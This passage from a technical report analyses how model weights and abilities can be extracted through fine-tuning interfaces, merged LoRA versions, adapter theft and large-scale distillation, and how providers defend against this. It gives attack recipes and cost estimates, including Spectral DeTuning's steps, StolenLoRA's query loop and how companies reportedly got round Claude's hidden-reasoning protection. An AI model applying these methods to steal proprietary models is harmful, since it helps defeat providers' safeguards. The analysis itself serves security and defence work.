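A hosted service protects hidden layers better than split fine-tuning does, because its customers see those layers respond only to vectors that text can produce. In split fine-tuning, customers can choose vectors that point in unused directions, which could expose weights that no text would reveal.

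### What fine-tuning adds to ordinary queries

A fine-tuning customer can compare the model before and after training. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn how the provider's fine-tuning works from whether and how the last layer changed. For example, if the tuned model's logits lie in the same subspace as the base model's, the provider probably did not change the output matrix. This would reveal something about the provider's training method but very little about the secret weights.

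The extra checkpoints don't much help the customer recover the last layer either. If the provider freezes the output matrix, every checkpoint shares the one the customer could have recovered from the base model. The hidden layers may differ between checkpoints, but the customer sees only how those differences affect the answers.

The service also reports losses, which an ordinary user doesn't get. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, showed that the losses from Google's fine-tuning service gave usable information about closed Gemini models. They didn't recover any weights, and Google has since restricted the service's settings.

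If a service reports one loss per training step, a customer would need at least 7 billion steps to recover 7 billion weights, by the count used earlier for split fine-tuning. A split fine-tuning customer could get as much data from about 835 texts.

Written answers aren't much more informative. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, about as much as one 16-bit weight, so exact recovery from text alone would take at least several billion tokens. These counts apply only to exact recovery. An attacker who starts from a good open model can train a functional copy with far less data.

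### A closed model behind an interface like Tinker's

Thinking Machines' Tinker is less restrictive than OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services. It hosts only open models, but a provider could offer a closed model through the same kind of interface.

According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page, the customer sends text with the target token for each position. A loss function written by the customer receives the log-probability of each target token.

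This would matter for a closed model. Customers choose the target tokens, so they could request the log-probability of any token at any position without a logit bias. Finding the width of a model that is 4,096 wide would take about 16.8 million log-probabilities (4,096 × 4,096). Each position in a text counts as a separate prompt, so about 8,200 passes over texts of 2,048 tokens would be enough. Recovering the whole output matrix for a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 64,000 passes. These estimates follow from the mathematics of Carlini and colleagues' attack, and nobody has published a test of them.

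A provider could close this route by returning only an average loss for each batch, but customers would lose much of the control that makes the interface useful. The provider would also have to decide whether to let customers download their adapters. An adapter contains none of the base model's weights, but the base model shapes it throughout training. The next section covers how much of the base model an attacker can recover from an adapter.

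## Can the base model be recovered from fine-tuned versions or adapters?

If a provider uses LoRA to fine-tune several models from one base and releases their full weights, an attacker can often recover the base almost exactly. Researchers showed this in 2024 on an image generator and a 7-billion-parameter language model. An adapter file reveals much less, because it contains only the change that fine-tuning made. No published study appears to have rebuilt a base model from adapters alone.

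### Separating the base from the changes

After LoRA training, the provider can add the adapter's product to the frozen weights and release the result as an ordinary model. This is called merging. A merged weight matrix is

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *W* belongs to the base, and *B* and *A* are the adapter's two small matrices. One merged matrix doesn't show which part of it was *W*. However, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, found that several merged versions of the same base are enough to separate the two.

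Their method, Spectral DeTuning, works because *BA* has a low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of components that singular value decomposition needs to reproduce it exactly. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096, but a typical LoRA update has a rank of 64 or less. Given *n* merged versions, the method looks for one shared matrix *W* and *n* low-rank matrices *Mᵢ* that minimize

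Σ ‖*W′ᵢ* − (*W* + *Mᵢ*)‖², where each *Mᵢ* has a rank of at most *r*.

The first guess at *W* is the average of all the versions. The method then repeats two steps:

1. It subtracts the current guess from each version and keeps the *r* largest components of the remainder. These form the new estimate of *Mᵢ*.
2. It subtracts each *Mᵢ* from its version and averages the results, which gives the next guess at *W*.

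This is easy to follow with diagonal matrices, whose components are their diagonal entries. Suppose the base has the diagonal (4, 7, 2), and each of three versions adds 3 to a different entry, so each change has rank 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | (7, 7, 2) | (4, 10, 2) | (4, 7, 5) | (5, 8, 3) |
| Remainder after subtracting (5, 8, 3) | (2, −1, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) | (−1, −1, 2) | |
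| Largest component | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | |
| Merged weights without it | (5, 7, 2) | (4, 8, 2) | (4, 7, 3) | (4.33, 7.33, 2.33) |

The first guess is off by 1 in every entry, the second by 1/3, and the third by 1/9. The error keeps shrinking by a factor of three each round.

Two versions wouldn't be enough, because the first two also fit a base of (7, 10, 2), which differs from each of them in only one entry. This base is ruled out by the third version, which differs from it in all three entries. The same reasoning applies to larger matrices. In exact arithmetic, three versions generally determine the base if their ranks add up to no more than the width of the matrix. This follows from linear algebra, and in practice Horwitz and colleagues used more than three versions.

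### Results on Mistral and Stable Diffusion

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on three public models so they could compare the recovered weights with the real ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, they used adapters that other people had posted on Civitai, an online marketplace. They fine-tuned the other two models themselves. They trained Mistral-7B first on example conversations and then, using a method called DPO, on pairs of better and worse answers.

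The table gives the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared difference from the true weights, averaged over layers. Lower is better.

| Base model | LoRA rank | Versions used | One version, as released | Average of the versions | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 16 | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
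| Mistral-7B, conversations | 64 | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 64 | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

An error of −16.5 means that a typical recovered weight is off by about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The attacker also recovers the provider's weights in their original order and scale, which no attack based only on a model's behaviour can do.

The recovered models behaved like the originals too. On a scale where 0 means identical images, the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.514 against the base, while the recovered model scored 0.009. But a low weight error wasn't always enough to reproduce the original's behavior. For the DPO versions of Mistral, the recovered model matched the original's answers only when the attacker had eight versions.

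The attack needs no data and little compute. It never runs the model, and it can solve each layer separately. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards. The attacker doesn't need to know the LoRA ranks in advance. Subtracting one fine-tuned version from another cancels the base weights and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks. By comparing all the pairs, Horwitz and colleagues worked out the individual ranks correctly in hundreds of combinations. The attacker can also tell whether the attack has worked, because the quantity it minimizes closely tracks the true error.

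These results probably depend on high-precision weight files. Providers often release weights in 16-bit formats, and rounding a weight near 0.02 to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.00006, thousands of times more than the errors above. Horwitz and colleagues don't report a test on merged weights rounded this way. A recovered base with errors of that size would probably still work, since any 16-bit model has similar rounding errors.

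The method recovers the model that all the versions were fine-tuned from, which may not be the provider's earliest model. If a provider fine-tunes all of its base model's weights for safety and then makes several LoRA versions, the attacker gets the safety-trained model. The attack is most worrying when the safety training is in the LoRA updates, because the recovered model then lacks that training. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had released several versions of a foundation model aligned in this way.

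### Higher ranks, full fine-tuning and missing components

Raising the LoRA rank made recovery harder. Horwitz and colleagues report two sets of ViT results, both labelled as using five fine-tuned versions. Increasing the rank from 16 to 32 worsened the log error from −13.5 to −4.8 in one set and from −15.3 to −9.6 in the other. An error of −4.8 is about as bad as using a fine-tuned version without any attack.

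However, a higher rank isn't a dependable defence. ViT's matrices are 768 wide, so three rank-32 versions should still contain enough information to determine the base, and a better algorithm might find it. Spectral DeTuning also recovered the base from six Stable Diffusion versions with ranks from 8 to 100, with a log error of −14.5. The method works better when it starts by looking for rank-1 changes and raises the rank whenever progress stalls. With that schedule, more than 95% of Stable Diffusion's layers reached a log error of −16 or lower, compared with less than 40% without it.

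The base model may also be harder to recover when the fine-tuned versions are similar. Horwitz and colleagues trained each Mistral version on a random 80% of the same dataset. If the changes had been unrelated, averaging 12 versions would have cut the squared error about twelvefold, but it fell only about fourfold. This suggests the versions had changed partly in the same direction, which might help explain why this test needed the most versions.

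Full fine-tuning changes every weight freely, so the differences no longer have the low rank that the method depends on. Horwitz and colleagues left this case open and called it probably the hardest. They also knew of no defence at the time.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for models that run on customers' devices. The provider removes the four largest components from each protected weight matrix before releasing the base, then adds them to the adapters. It splits each adapter into a file that anyone can read and a key that stays in secure hardware. The model works exactly as before with the key, but without it Stable Diffusion produces meaningless images and the perplexity of Llama 3 rises by 8,793.

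Spectral DeTuning's error stayed high against this defence even when the attacker had many adapters, as expected, since the released files now share a base with its largest components missing. But ordinary fine-tuning repaired much of the damage. On a score that measures how well images match their captions, the original Stable Diffusion reached 0.267 and the protected base 0.118. One pass over 100,000 training images raised the protected base's score to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. With 64 components removed instead of four, the score after fine-tuning was only 0.187.

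Ahn and colleagues say this resists known attacks in practice, but they give no formal guarantee. The resistance also depends on keeping the keys from the customer. A customer who could read the combined weights for several adapters would have the merged versions that Spectral DeTuning needs.

### Merged weights, adapters and hosted models

Whether Spectral DeTuning applies therefore depends on what the provider delivers.

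| What the provider delivers | What the customer holds | What happens to the base |
|---|---|---|
| Several merged versions | *W* + *B₁A₁*, *W* + *B₂A₂* and so on | Spectral DeTuning may recover it |
| One merged version | *W* + *BA* | Many different bases fit |
| A merged version and its adapter | *W* + *BA*, *B* and *A* | Subtraction reveals it immediately |
| An adapter only | *B* and *A* | The file doesn't contain *W* |
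| Hosted access only | Answers from the tuned model | There are no weights to separate |

Giving each customer only one merged model may not protect the base model, because customers could pool their copies or one customer could order several fine-tuning jobs. But anyone with a merged model already has a complete working copy with most of the base's abilities, so recovering the base mainly gives them the model without its fine-tuning.

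Spectral DeTuning doesn't apply to OpenAI's and Google's closed models, which are available only as hosted services, and it is unnecessary on Tinker, where the base models are public. If a provider offered adapters for a secret base model, it would still have to host that model itself. Collecting more adapters wouldn't help the attack, because none of the adapter files contains the base weights *W*.

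### What an adapter can reveal about its base

The base influences the adapter through the activations and gradients used in training. With LoRA, a layer that receives the activations *x* produces

*y* = *Wx* + *sBAx*

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training usually starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the adapter has no effect at first.

Let *G* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the frozen matrix *W*. It is a sum over the tokens in the batch:

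*G* = Σ *gₜxₜᵀ*

where *xₜ* is the activation vector that enters the layer at token *t*, and *gₜ* is the gradient at the layer's output. The activations depend on the hidden layers below and the gradients on the hidden layers above.

The gradient for *B* is *sGAᵀ*, a relation that *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) also uses. The gradient for *A* is *sBᵀG*, which is zero at the first step because *B* is zero. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate *η*, the adapter has therefore changed the layer by

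−*ηs²GAᵀA*.

This is the frozen layer's gradient, projected onto the few directions in *A*. *LoRA and Privacy* (Hu, Düngler and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the first step of standard LoRA as a random projection of the gradient. According to *LoRA-GA²* (2026), the same kind of projection remains the main term over several small steps, although *A* also starts to change.

The projection discards information, so different activation vectors can produce the same adapter. For example, suppose one token has *x* = (1, 2, −1) and *g* = (0.5, −1), and the adapter has rank 1 with *A* = (1, 1, 0). Then *Ax* = 3, and with *s* = 1 and *η* = 0.1, the first step sets *B* to −0.1 × 3 × (0.5, −1) = (−0.15, 0.3). The activation vector affects this result only through *Ax*, so *x* = (0, 3, 5) would have given the same adapter.

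In a model of width 4,096, a rank-16 adapter reduces each activation vector to 16 numbers, and training then sums the contributions of every token in the batch. Later steps add more batches, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the updates. The finished adapter file contains only the combined result.

A rank-16 adapter on two attention matrices in each of 32 layers of this width has about 8.4 million parameters. By the count used earlier for exact recovery, recovering 7 billion hidden weights would take more than 800 such adapters, even if every parameter supplied a separate equation. The equations would also be non-linear, as in split fine-tuning.

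### What researchers have measured in adapters

The closest measurement identifies a base model but doesn't reconstruct it. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) studied seven versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. All seven had the same architecture but different pretrained weights. They trained 168 adapters on eight image-classification tasks and compared the directions of the adapters' updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

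Adapters trained on the same task had an average similarity of 0.42 if they shared a base and about 0.0002 if they didn't. The average was only 0.014 for adapters that shared a base but were trained on different tasks. Comparing each adapter with reference adapters from all seven bases identified the right base every time, even when the references were trained on other tasks.

This method could help an attacker find out whether a supposedly secret base is a public model. If it is, the attacker already has access to the weights. But the method needs reference adapters for every candidate, and Kawamoto and colleagues didn't test whether it detects a private model fine-tuned from a public one.

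Other studies have measured what adapters reveal about their training data. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) predicts how many images were used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, with an average error of 0.36 images for sets of one to six. *W2T* (2026) uses an adapter's weights to predict its accuracy and attributes of its training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identifies the subject area of the data, although less reliably from weight changes than from activations or generated text.

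Hu and colleagues went further and tested whether a particular record was in the training set. Their attack was almost always right, but it assumed an attacker who knew every other record and could choose which one to test. These leaks matter to a customer who publishes an adapter trained on private data, but they don't show how much of the provider's base model can be recovered from an adapter.

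### Stealing the adapter instead of the base

When a company fine-tunes a public base, its only secret is the adapter. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, attacked image classifiers of this kind through ordinary queries. The attacker knows the names of the classes, such as bird species, and proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and an image generator turns them into pictures.
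2. The attacker trains its own LoRA adapter on the pictures, using the intended class of each one as its label.
3. It generates more pictures and sends the victim those on which its copy is unsure or disagrees with the intended label.
4. It trains on the victim's answers and repeats the process until it runs out of queries.

The victims were ViT-Base models with rank-4 adapters. The table shows the copies' accuracy after 10,000 queries, both when the attacker had the same public base model as the victim and when it had a different one.

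| Task | Victim | Copy, same base | Copy, different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| General objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

The paper's headline result, a copy with 96.6% of the victim's accuracy, was for indoor scenes with the same base model. The best result with a different base model was 76.1%.

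Having the same base model as the victim seems to matter more than the choice of attack. KnockoffNets, an older method that sends the victim existing photographs, averaged 79% across the five tasks with the same base and 24% with a different one. StolenLoRA averaged 83% and 57%. These drops may not be due to the mismatch alone, because the other base was trained by a different method on fewer images and may have been a weaker starting point.

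StolenLoRA produces a functional copy of the adapted model. Wang and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy but didn't compare the stolen adapter's weights with the original's. The attack also reveals nothing about a secret base model, because the attacker supplies its own base. Spectral DeTuning recovers both the base and each fine-tuned version's low-rank change, but it requires the full merged weights.

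Withholding probabilities offered limited protection. When the victim model returned only its chosen class, a simpler version of the attack, which queries the victim with every generated image, saw its score on birds with the same base fall from 75.4% to 67.0%. With a different base, returning less information sometimes improved the copy.

Wang and colleagues also tried training two adapters that are both accurate but give different probabilities, then choosing one at random for each query. On the bird task with the same base, this reduced the KnockoffNets copy's score from about 71% to 21%, but reduced the full StolenLoRA attack's score by only 9.6 points.

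## What would a full copy cost, and how can a provider raise that cost?

Nobody has reported copying a large language model through fine-tuning access, so the cost of doing so has not been measured. Companies that want a closed model's abilities have found it easier to query the public service millions of times and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to one company in three months. Providers can make copying slower, riskier and easier to notice, but any customer who gets useful answers can train on them.

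### Five routes compared

| Route | What the attacker gets | Queries or computation | Largest model tested | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery at a cut point | The hidden weights, apart from symmetries | At least 1.7 million vectors for 7 billion weights, with no known method for a whole stack | Single feed-forward blocks from models of up to 1 billion parameters | Chosen activations may look unusual |
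| Training replacements for hidden layers | A functional copy, if few layers are hidden | 51,000 examples in the main language-model tests | Llama2-70B | Low, because ordinary data works |
| Growing an emulator | A functional copy | Untested; the nearest experiment took 1.3 × 10²¹ operations | A half-depth model with 4.5 billion parameters | Low, because most of the training is on the attacker's machines |
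| Distilling ordinary outputs | Some of the model's abilities | Hundreds of thousands to 151 million exchanges | Commercial models such as Claude Opus | High in total, but spread over thousands of accounts |
| Stealing the weight files | The exact weights | No queries or training | Any size | Depends on the provider's internal security |

The small experiments are a poor basis for estimating how many vectors an attacker would need to copy a large model. LLaMA-3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and a width of 16,384. The count used earlier gives a minimum of about 25 million vectors for exact recovery, or 12,000 texts of 2,048 tokens. Shi and Fu's attack on single feed-forward blocks used about 545 times its minimum, and an attack on LLaMA-3.1 405B would need 13 billion vectors at the same ratio. But that assumes their method would work on a whole stack of blocks, which nobody has shown.

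The amount of computation needed to grow an emulator is just as uncertain. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, retraining half of an 8-billion-parameter model's layers took 50 billion tokens and 13% of the computation used to train the full model. If retraining half of LLaMA-3.1 405B's layers also took 50 billion tokens, it would take about two days on 1,000 H100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed. If it took 13% of the full model's training computation, it would take about four and a half months on the same processors. No experiment shows which estimate is closer.

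Someone who steals the weight files avoids all of this. At 16 bits per weight, LLaMA-3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under two hours. Fine-tuning access doesn't help with this kind of theft, which requires an intruder or an insider. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. Hardware enclaves protect against file theft better than any of the protections below, but they don't stop distillation.

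### Distillation through public services

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms. OpenAI has complained of this since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Google cited an attack that made 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

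Anthropic's later counts were much higher:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
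| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

Many of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, because it is especially useful training data. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Claude's interface hid the raw reasoning and returned a coded reference that let later requests draw on it. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this protection by saving the references, opening new sessions and getting Claude to turn them back into text.

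Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed customers the answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it didn't have to query Claude for them.

The US government has made similar accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to the advisory, the Chinese government probably knew, and distillation is at the core of how these companies develop AI.

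The advisory's timeline is inconsistent, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025, so the two models could have contributed only to later versions.

Chen and Zhang (2026) covered Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated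 distillation attacks* that China's government has also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

Tian's argument is about motives and the legitimacy of distillation, and doesn't address the account records. But the public evidence comes almost entirely from the accusers, who have commercial or political reasons to emphasize the threat. It is also much better evidence of how many exchanges took place than of what the companies gained, because the reports don't measure how closely any of the resulting models matches Claude. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities.

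### What fine-tuning access would add

Anthropic's reports don't describe any campaign that used fine-tuning access. This is only weak evidence that such access is unhelpful, since none of the hosted services described earlier offers split fine-tuning or emulators. The reports do show that a company can collect training data from a leading model on a huge scale without fine-tuning access.

Split fine-tuning would give an attacker far more data per token than written answers do. A token of text carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers carries 65,536. One pass over 10,000 texts of 2,048 tokens would therefore return as many bits as 79 billion tokens of written answers. Much of that data may be redundant, and no published attack on a language model has shown how much an attacker could gain from it.

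Hosted fine-tuning gives a company that wants a competing product little more than ordinary queries do. An emulator gives it real weights, but an open model may be just as good a starting point. Split fine-tuning could add the most, especially for an attacker who wants a high-fidelity copy, but it is the least tested case.

### Limits on queries and precision

Query limits can slow an attacker who needs far more data than honest customers do. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between an attack's token count, which determines its price, and its query count, which determines how long it takes under a rate limit. An attacker can sometimes finish sooner by paying for more tokens per query, so a provider has to limit both tokens and queries.

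A limit on the number of vectors exchanged at a cut point would also prevent normal training if it were low enough to prevent exact recovery. Three passes over 10,000 texts of 2,048 tokens involve about 61 million vectors, which is 36 times the minimum needed to recover 7 billion weights.

Per-account limits are also weak against distillation. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. An honest company running automated coding agents could easily exceed that rate. The US agencies recommend also looking at patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage or individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

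Rounding the numbers a provider returns hinders attacks that rely on small differences, but not reliably, and it does not protect written answers. In split fine-tuning, honest customers train on the same rounded numbers that attackers see, so coarse rounding could make their models worse. No published experiment appears to have measured how much rounding would stop an attacker without harming customers' training.

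### Detecting unusual use

A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic uses classifiers to find such patterns, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

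Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but a customer can still be charged for a legitimate request that was blocked. If errors were spread evenly at that rate, a customer making 5,000 requests a day would lose up to five of them.

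Even a 99% reduction in exchanges might not be enough. It would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million, and Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Providers also can't easily detect a company that buys conversations from someone else.

A provider can also make its model's answers less useful for training. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, and a measure called preserved thinking prevents developers from editing the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block of reasoning have changed. Some legitimate software makes such changes, for instance to shorten a long conversation. Its developers have to rewrite the software or let the service drop the reasoning, which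 can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

The US agencies go further and suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a stolen dataset without alerting the thief, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing why.

In split fine-tuning, a provider could check whether incoming activations resemble those that real text produces. This might catch a customer who sends a vector with a single nonzero entry, as in the simplest attack on a linear layer. It would be less likely to catch one who makes tiny changes to real activations, and it would miss one who trains a surrogate on ordinary text. It could also flag honest customers who add noise to protect their data. These are inferences from how the attacks work, since nobody appears to have published a test of such a detector on a language model.

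### Identity checks

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Without such checks, bans may achieve little. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

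A determined company can still use a front. MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious links to it, which sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and, Anthropic believes, collected its users' conversations. Honest customers have to provide personal or company documents, and some may lose access because they can't. The burden should be lighter for split fine-tuning or offsite tuning, because a provider would probably sign a contract with each customer anyway. The provider would then also know whom to pursue if a copy appeared.

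### Watermarks

Watermarks help only after a copy has been made. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* proposes Sigil, a method that marks the layers the customer holds, even though the provider can't see or edit their weights. The provider chooses a secret string of bits and a secret direction for each bit. A bit reads as 1 if the activations point along its direction and 0 if they point against it.

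For example, suppose one direction is (1, −1, 2) and the customer sends the activations (0.5, 1, 0.1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the bit reads as 0. If the secret bit is 1, the provider adds an extra term to the gradient it returns, which pushes the customer's layers towards a positive result. The customer embeds the mark by training as usual. The provider keeps the term small relative to the ordinary gradient so that it is hard to notice.

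In tests on two datasets and four network designs, the provider could reliably detect the mark, which survived the removal attempts and had only a limited effect on accuracy. The tests used one method of detecting suspicious gradients, so a customer with a better one might find the mark. Customers may also object to a provider secretly altering their layers. Attacks that misuse the same returned gradients inspired the design, so an honest customer has good reason to look for such changes and block them.

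Sigil marks only the customer's own layers, so it wouldn't mark a surrogate that the customer trained to replace the provider's hidden layers. A provider could instead train the whole model to give secret responses to unusual trigger inputs. But if the customer trains the surrogate on ordinary questions, the training data might not include any triggers, so the surrogate might not learn those responses.

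### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate with numbers it can't read. *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023) used it in split training to stop the provider from reconstructing the customer's data from activations. The customer encrypts its activations, the provider runs its layers on the encrypted values, and the customer decrypts the result. The provider's weights remain unencrypted on its side, and the customer still gets the output.

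A simple example shows why that output can reveal the weights. Suppose the provider's hidden layer multiplies its input by 3. The customer disguises its input, 5, by multiplying it by a secret number, 7. The provider receives 35 and returns 105, and the customer divides by 7 to get 15. The provider never learns that the input was 5, but the customer can divide 15 by 5 to find that the hidden weight is 3.

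Real encryption is far stronger, but the customer still gets matching inputs and outputs, which are all it needs to train a surrogate. Encrypting the provider's weights instead would let someone else's computer run the model without being able to read it, but the customer would still need readable answers and could train on those. Secure multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other, has the same limit.

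Encryption also slows training and adds communication. Nguyen and colleagues made training about six times faster than an earlier encrypted design and cut communication by a factor of almost 160, but their heartbeat classifier had only two convolutional layers, two pooling layers and one fully connected layer. In the scheme they used, each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and after a fixed number of multiplications the result can no longer be decrypted correctly. Resetting the noise takes a lot of computation, which would be a serious problem for a language model with dozens of transformer blocks.

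Encrypting the customer's activations could make the provider's weights easier to steal. A provider that can't read the incoming vectors can't check whether they came from real text, so a dishonest customer could send specially chosen ones without standing out.
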